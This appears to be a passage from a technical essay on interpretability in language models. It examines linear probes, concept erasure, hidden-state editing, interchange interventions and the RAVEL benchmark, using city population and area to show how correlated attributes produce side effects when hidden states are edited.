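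SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that He and colleagues also tested, keeps the covariance between the hidden states and the diagnosis. This doesn't avoid the ceiling, because SPLINCE makes the same direction unreadable as LEACE does. For retrained linear models, the two methods differed by at most 0.009.

Regressing the tube out of the hidden states did worse. Across three models, it *increased* a neural network's ability to detect the tube within diagnosis groups by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unedited hidden states. Similarly, an exact population coordinate carries no information about area among equally populous cities, but subtracting 0.574a from it adds that information.

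The evidence for TC-LEACE is still limited. He et al. tested it on yes-or-no properties in image models, and it helped mostly when the two properties were strongly associated. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly associated, the overall benefit wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Small groups are also a problem. Few patients without a pneumothorax had a chest tube, so TC-LEACE had only about 100 positive examples to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from. In that group, a linear attacker did slightly better on new images after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. A researcher with 1,000 cities and 5,120 dimensions would have a similar problem, and would probably need to compress the hidden states before erasing anything.

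## Testing by changing the hidden state

The tests so far compare a probe's output with known figures. Erasure also edits hidden states, but only to find out what a new probe can still recover. None of these tests checks step 4 of the usual argument, that the model uses the information when it answers questions about population. To test that, a researcher changes the hidden state partway through a run and looks at the model's answer.

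For example, the researcher asks the model for Manila's population, adds a multiple of the population direction to Manila's hidden state, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the model uses the direction, the answer should rise as the multiple grows. The researcher then makes the same edit while asking for Manila's area. Any change in that answer is a *side effect*. A direction that represents only population should change the population answer but not the area answer.

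### What a push does to each answer

The two-attribute model predicts the side effects of different directions. Suppose again that the hidden state is

h = pu + av

where u and v are directions of length 1 with an overlap of q, and suppose that later layers recover both attributes exactly. Adding u raises the recovered population by one standard deviation and leaves area alone, while adding v does the reverse. The side effect of any mixture is therefore the amount of v it contains for each unit of u.

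| Direction of the push | Change in area per unit of population, q = 0 | The same, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| u, on which the model writes population | 0 | 0 |
| u + rv, the covariance direction of one-component PLS | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Weights of a noise-free least-squares probe | 0 | −0.50 |

Moving the hidden state along the covariance direction changes area 0.57 times as much as population, however well the model separates the two. This happens because population and area are correlated across the training cities, so a side effect on area doesn't by itself show that the model mixes the attributes.

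In the last row, the directions overlap, so a least-squares probe cancels area by using weights proportional to u − qv. These weights read population perfectly, but pushing the hidden state along them also subtracts area. A probe can therefore read population without interference from area and still change area when used to edit, for the same reason that Haufe and colleagues distinguish weights from patterns.

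### Editing populations in Llama 2

Heinzerling and Inui tested edits on nine numeric attributes, using 100 held-out entities for each. They added PLS directions to the hidden states, varying the size of the edit in 80 steps over the range of values found in the training data. Because later parts of a model can partly undo an edit, they edited five neighbouring layers at once, centred about 30% of the way through the model, at up to four tokens around the end of the entity's name. They measured the effect as the Spearman correlation between the size of the edit and the number in the model's answer, averaged over entities.

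One of their examples is Zittau, a town in eastern Germany. Without an edit, Llama 2 13B gave its population as 40,000. The first step along the top population direction raised the answer to 10 million, and further steps raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Moving in the opposite direction lowered the answer to 12,000. The researchers suggest that the model settles on numbers common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world.

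The rank correlation for Zittau is 0.98, although the first step multiplied the answer by 250 and several later steps didn't change it. A rank correlation ignores the size of an effect, as partial correlation does when used to judge contamination. If a push steadily moved area, but only a hundredth as much as population, the side effect would still have a rank correlation of 1.

The average effect on the intended attribute was 0.65 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter version. The average side effects were 0.53 and 0.58, respectively. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that attributes in the smaller model share directions running from "small" to "large", which the model converts into people, metres or years depending on the context. They suggest that the larger model combines these shared directions with directions specific to each attribute. They say this needs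 more testing.

The contrast between the models may be much smaller than those averages suggest. The paper also reports the effect for each of the nine attributes, and in the larger model these average 0.74, not 0.85. With that figure, intended effects exceed side effects by about 0.16 in the larger model and 0.13 in the smaller one. This small difference is weak evidence that the larger model has more specific directions.

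The individual values are more informative about population and area. The table gives the effects of pushing along population directions.

| Attribute in the question | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Area | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Elevation | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Latitude | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Longitude | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Year founded | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Birth year | 0.71 | 0.76 |
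| Death year | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Start of career | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The table follows the axis labels on the published chart, but the example in the chart's caption swaps the axes. If the caption is right, the side effect on area would be 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.34 in the larger one. Under either reading, the population directions move area about as consistently as they move unrelated attributes, or less consistently.

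If the side effects came mainly from the natural correlation between attributes, the side effect on area should stand out, and birth year should hardly respond, since people have birth years and places have populations. Latitude and elevation should also respond slightly negatively, because both have a slightly negative correlation with population in Wikidata, yet all the side effects are positive. If the averages keep the sign, as the paper's formula implies, pushing the hidden state towards "more populous" tends to produce larger numbers of every kind. That fits a shared magnitude direction better than confounding by area.

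As with Takagi and colleagues' probes on full questions, the direction might still represent the size of the answer rather than a property of the place. Editing the hidden state when the prompt contains only the place's name, and asking the question afterwards, would distinguish these possibilities.

### Side effects that ought to happen

Heinzerling and Inui point out that some side effects may be correct. If an edit makes the model place someone's birth in 1950 instead of 1850, the death year should usually change too. In the larger model, the birth-year directions changed the career start year as consistently as the birth year, with a correlation of 0.84 for both. This could mean that the model has one direction for both dates, that the probe blends two directions, or that the model works out a plausible career date from the new birth year.

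A similar ambiguity affects population and area. Suppose the model has no stored value for a town's area and estimates it from the population. Raising the population by one standard deviation should then raise the best linear estimate of area by r, or 0.574 standard deviations. The covariance direction produces a side effect of the same size when the model stores the attributes separately, so measuring the side effect more precisely would not distinguish the two explanations.

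Cities whose area the model reliably gives correctly make a better test. Manila's boundaries don't move when its population grows, so a model that has stored the city's area should give the same answer after the edit. Another option is to state the area in the prompt. If the edit still changed the answer, the change would probably not come from a reasonable estimate of area based on population.

### Edits that change a comparison

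An edit might change the number a model gives without affecting its other uses of that number. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) therefore edited hidden states while the model made comparisons, such as whether one footballer was born before another. They tested birth year, death year and latitude in Llama 3 8B, and repeated the birth-year test in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

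They first removed people and places whose values the model didn't know. They then fitted a five-component PLS probe at the last token of each name, which predicted the values with an R² above 0.8. They shifted the second name's hidden state along the first PLS component, left the first name's unchanged, and counted how often the yes-or-no answer changed. As a control, they repeated the shift along a random direction.

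For birth and death years, edits along the PLS direction changed far more answers than edits along the random one. The difference was much smaller for latitude, possibly because the model wasn't using latitude to answer. Even with the best prompt, it got only 56% of latitude comparisons right, which is close to guessing. The edits worked only in about the first half of the layers, presumably because the model had already passed the information on to later tokens by the second half.

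These results support step 4 for dates, since the same kind of direction affects both recall and comparison. But the score counts any changed answer, even if it didn't change in the direction of the push. El-Shangiti and colleagues also tested each direction only on its own attribute, so their main results don't show whether it affects other attributes. It would be simple to adapt the experiment to test this. One would push the hidden state for Altamira along a population direction, then ask the model whether Altamira has more people than Manila and whether it has a larger area.

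### Swapping a value between cities

A push requires the researcher to choose its size. An *interchange intervention* takes the size from another input. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, a base and a source, and replaces the base's position along a direction with the source's:

h′ = h + ((h_source − h) · v)v

Here v is a unit vector. If v represents population alone, after a swap from Manila into Altamira, the model should give Manila's population for Altamira and still give Altamira's area.

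How much a researcher can learn from the swap depends on which cities they choose. Suppose the hidden state has exact coordinates for population and area, and the researcher swaps along the covariance direction (1, r). The table gives the result in standard deviations from the average city.

| Swap | Population before and after | Area before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Large, populous city into small, thinly populated one | −1 → 1.37 | −1 → 0.36 |
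| Compact, populous city into sprawling, thinly populated one | −1 → −0.36 | 1 → 1.37 |

A clean direction would move population from −1 to 1 in both rows and leave area unchanged. In the first row, the mixed direction appears to change population successfully, with a slight overshoot. In the second, population moves barely a third of the way, and area increases although the source city is compact. Manila and Altamira are a much harder test than most random pairs, which resemble the first row more than the second. A test on random pairs would therefore make the direction look better than it is.

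### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark built around such swaps, called Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models. It covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects, occupations and 3,552 cities. Each city has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude, but no population or area.

The *Cause* score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the source's value. The *Iso* score, short for isolation, is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. Suppose a researcher has found a set of directions for "continent" and replaces Paris's values along them with Tokyo's. The model's answer for the continent of Paris should change from Europe to Asia, which counts towards Cause. Its answer for the language people speak in Paris should remain French, which counts towards Iso. The overall score is the average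 of the two.

An edit that does nothing averages about 50%, because its Iso score is near 100% and its Cause score is near zero. The two scores are therefore more useful separately.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the directions in Llama 2 7B. Their linear probe looks for a subspace whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) does without a probe. It performs swaps during training and adjusts the subspace until the model's answer matches the source's value. *Multi-task DAS* also penalises changes to other attributes:

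loss = L_cause + average of L_iso over the other attributes

The linear probe scored 48.8% on entities absent from training and 50.9% on new prompts about familiar entities, so by this measure it was no better than leaving the hidden state unchanged. On the same two tests, DAS scored 56.5% and 57.3%, and multi-task DAS scored 60.1% and 65.6%.

Latitude and longitude are the closest city attributes to population and area, since all four are numbers. These are the scores for cities absent from training:

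| Method | Latitude, Cause | Latitude, Iso | Longitude, Cause | Longitude, Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.2% | 58.1% | 54.0% | 38.2% |
| DAS | 63.2% | 52.7% | 56.6% | 50.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 47.6% | 91.4% | 46.0% | 93.1% |

For latitude, multi-task DAS changes the intended answer about as often as the linear probe does, but it leaves the other attributes unchanged 91.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the probe. Both methods are tested on the same model, so many of the probe's side effects must come from the choice of subspace rather than from the model failing to keep the attributes separate. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that a population probe's side effects might be avoidable.

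Some pairs of attributes are harder to separate than others. Huang and colleagues found that latitude and longitude remained difficult to separate even with multi-task training, and that the same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods. The high Iso score is consistent with this because it is an average over five other attributes. Longitude could change in 43% of swaps and the average would still be 91.4% if the other four never changed. Huang and colleagues describe latitude and longitude as less correlated than country and continent or country and time zone, but as having the same possible answers. The overlap may therefore be due more to both being numbers of degrees than to where cities are located. Population and area are also both numbers, though their typical sizes and units differ.

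RAVEL's probes also differ from the regressions discussed here because they treat numerical values as categories, using the first token of the number when there are too many values. For unseen cities, they classified latitude correctly only 18% of the time. A ridge or PLS probe uses the order of the values, so it could do considerably better or worse in a swap.

The results for Nobel laureates' birth years show how hard it is to edit exact numbers. With multi-task DAS, a swap produced the source's birth year for only 2.0% of laureates absent from training, and for 12.3% when the laureates had appeared in training but the prompts were new. The Iso scores were 85.2% and 83.9%, but they mean little when the edit rarely works. Scoring by exact match also hides edits that move the answer most of the way, because it counts 1921 as a failure when the source's year is 1920. For population, a score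 based on how far the answer moves would be more useful.

The results also depend on which layer is edited. For the country of a city, the Iso score of multi-task DAS rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, halfway through the model. Heinzerling and Inui centred their edits on an earlier point, so some of the side effects may reflect a stage before the model has separated the attributes. But moving the edit later risks making it ineffective, since El-Shangiti and colleagues found that edits to a name stop working at around the halfway point.

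### Concepts with a known correlation

City attributes are correlated naturally, but in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose how strongly concepts were correlated. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By repeating sentences with a chosen combination, such as positive sentiment and a scientific subject, they could vary the correlation between two concepts from low to complete.

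The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They also trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels, so for each concept they picked the feature that correlated best with it.

The probes identified their concepts about equally well at training-data correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. They beat the sparse autoencoders at correlations up to 0.9. According to Mueller and colleagues, other benchmarks, including MIB (2025), also suggest that sparse autoencoders generally do worse than simple supervised methods such as probes. They add that MIB evaluates steering one concept at a time, so it doesn't measure how an edit affects other concepts.

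The threshold of 0.5 is close to the correlation of 0.574 between area and population, and far below the 0.98 between birth year and start of career, but it probably doesn't apply directly to these attributes. Tense and voice are visible in the sentence, so the hidden state can represent them with little noise. In the two-attribute model, a least-squares probe mixes attributes only when its target is noisy. A population the language model has to recall is likely to be noisier than the tense of an input sentence, so confounding could begin at a much lower correlation.

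The researchers next edited hidden states using only the sparse autoencoder features. They set each concept's best feature to five times its highest value in training and measured how the probabilities of all the concepts changed. *Selectivity* is the change in the intended concept's probability divided by the total change in the others. A selectivity of 1 means the others together changed as much as the intended one.

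Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three types of autoencoder, the two models and two levels of correlation. Most features had responded to only one concept when the researchers tested them as detectors, but editing them changed several concepts. Similarly, editing the hidden state along the direction of a probe that responds only to population may also change area.

In Pythia-70M, raising the correlation between concepts in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 for one type of autoencoder but increased it from 0.29 to 0.50 for another. This correlation therefore can't be the only cause of the side effects.

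Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the features interfere with each other. The effect of editing two at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. So two directions can act independently even if each changes both concepts, as u + rv and v + ru would in the two-attribute model. Showing that the population and area directions don't interact therefore doesn't show that each changes only its own attribute, and testing that requires asking the model about both.

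All the concepts in this study were categories, and the sentences came from a narrow grammar. The edits also pushed the features well beyond their usual values. The study measured the effects with a probe on the final layer, which could itself confuse correlated concepts. An experiment on a city's population and area does not need such a probe, because one can ask the model for the values.

### Directions that predict well and change nothing

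Editing the hidden state along some probe directions changes almost nothing. As described earlier, Emneby and colleagues found this for a least-squares probe of birth year in Llama-2-7B, while editing along the direction from a ridge probe on the same hidden states shifted the model's answers.

They call a probe *intervention-faithful* if an edit that should change the quantity by some amount changes the model's output accordingly. They measure the failure to do so with

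L_int = E‖ỹ − g(f + δf)‖²

where f is the original value, δf is the intended change, g gives the correct output for any value and ỹ is the output after the edit. A good prediction from the hidden state plays no part in this score.

Their first test used a small transformer trained on symbols from a simple random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol, the transformer has to track the probability of each state, and the researchers could calculate these probabilities and the correct output exactly. They used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling error could not affect the probe. The least-squares probe's squared error in recovering the probabilities was about one-fortieth of the best ridge probe's, but its intervention loss was about 110 times as high (0.214 compared with 0.00195).

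Testing on held-out data would not have revealed the problem. On sequences left out of training, the least-squares probe still predicted more than ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, but editing its direction still had no effect. Checking a population probe's accuracy on new cities, the usual test, could therefore miss the same fault.

For birth years, the researchers used prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" and swapped values among 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They compared the model's expected decade after each swap with the source person's birth decade. The table also includes DAS, which learned its direction from the swaps.

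| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Angle from the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, best penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

Without any edit, the loss is 13.7. The square root of the loss gives the typical distance from the source's decade, which fell from about 37 years to 27 with ridge and 25 with DAS. Even the best direction left most of the distance, perhaps because one direction at one layer can't carry all of the model's information about a birth year.

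An intermediate penalty worked best, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of edits rather than by prediction accuracy. Their evidence for this on a language model is limited to one attribute in one model, and they chose the penalty on the same people they used to measure its effect.

### Whether the better penalty brings in other attributes

The same penalty could make confounding worse, because ridge shrinks the small difference between two correlated attributes more than what they have in common. For birth years, Emneby and colleagues found that a penalty of λ = 10,000, or 1.25 per person, worked best. With that penalty, a principal component with a variance of 10 keeps 89% of its least-squares weight, while one with a variance of 0.1 keeps only 7%. This helps if the low-variance component holds noise, but if it holds the difference between birth year and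 start of career, the penalty removes most of what separates the two dates.

Choosing λ by its effect on birth-year answers doesn't prevent this. If a swap moves both dates, and the source's dates follow the usual correlation, the model's birth-year answer will still move the right way. The researchers didn't ask the model about any other attribute, so the direction could have a large side effect on the start of career without raising the loss.

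The small angle between the ridge and DAS directions is evidence that an edit along the ridge direction changes the birth-year answer, but not that it leaves other attributes alone, because DAS was trained only to change that answer. In RAVEL, plain DAS left other attributes alone in only about half of the latitude swaps, while the multi-task version did so in over 90%.

The danger is smaller for population and area because their difference varies much more, but it remains. It would be sensible to try each penalty on both questions and choose the one that changes population most for a given change in area. Heinzerling and Inui suggest a related approach, adding a constraint against side effects to the regression itself.

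### Locating the mixing

Matched cities can help show whether a side effect comes from the probe or the model. If population and area don't correlate in the training cities, the covariance direction is u. In the two-attribute model, pushing the hidden state along u changes population alone, even when u and v overlap. A researcher could fit one one-component PLS probe to matched cities and another to ordinary cities, then compare their side effects on area.

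If matching removes the side effect, the correlation in the training data caused it. If area still changes, the model may use the same direction for both attributes or infer one from the other. A third attribute, such as fame, could also produce the change if it is still correlated with population after matching.

Unnatural hidden states can also confuse the result. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that an edit may push activations to values that never occur and so activate pathways the model does not normally use. Heinzerling and Inui limited their pushes to the range in the training data, but they added the push to each entity's existing value, so a city already near the top of the range could end up far beyond it. The answer of 7.5 billion for Zittau suggests that this problem occurs in practice.

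Swaps avoid extreme values along the chosen direction, but they can still create unusual combinations. Giving Altamira Manila's value would produce a hidden state that combines a population of nearly two million with everything else the model represents about a remote municipality. So the mismatched pairs that best expose a mixed direction are also the most likely to produce a hidden state unlike any the model has processed. Repeating the test with smaller changes and less extreme pairs would show whether the side effect depends on the hidden state leaving its usual range.

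The population direction may still carry information about area even if pushing the hidden state along it leaves the model's answer about area unchanged. The model may not use the area information at the edited layer to answer that question, or earlier layers may already have copied it to later tokens. The researcher should first push along a direction trained on area, at the same layer and token. The unchanged answer is evidence that the population direction is free of area information only if pushing along the area direction does change the answer.
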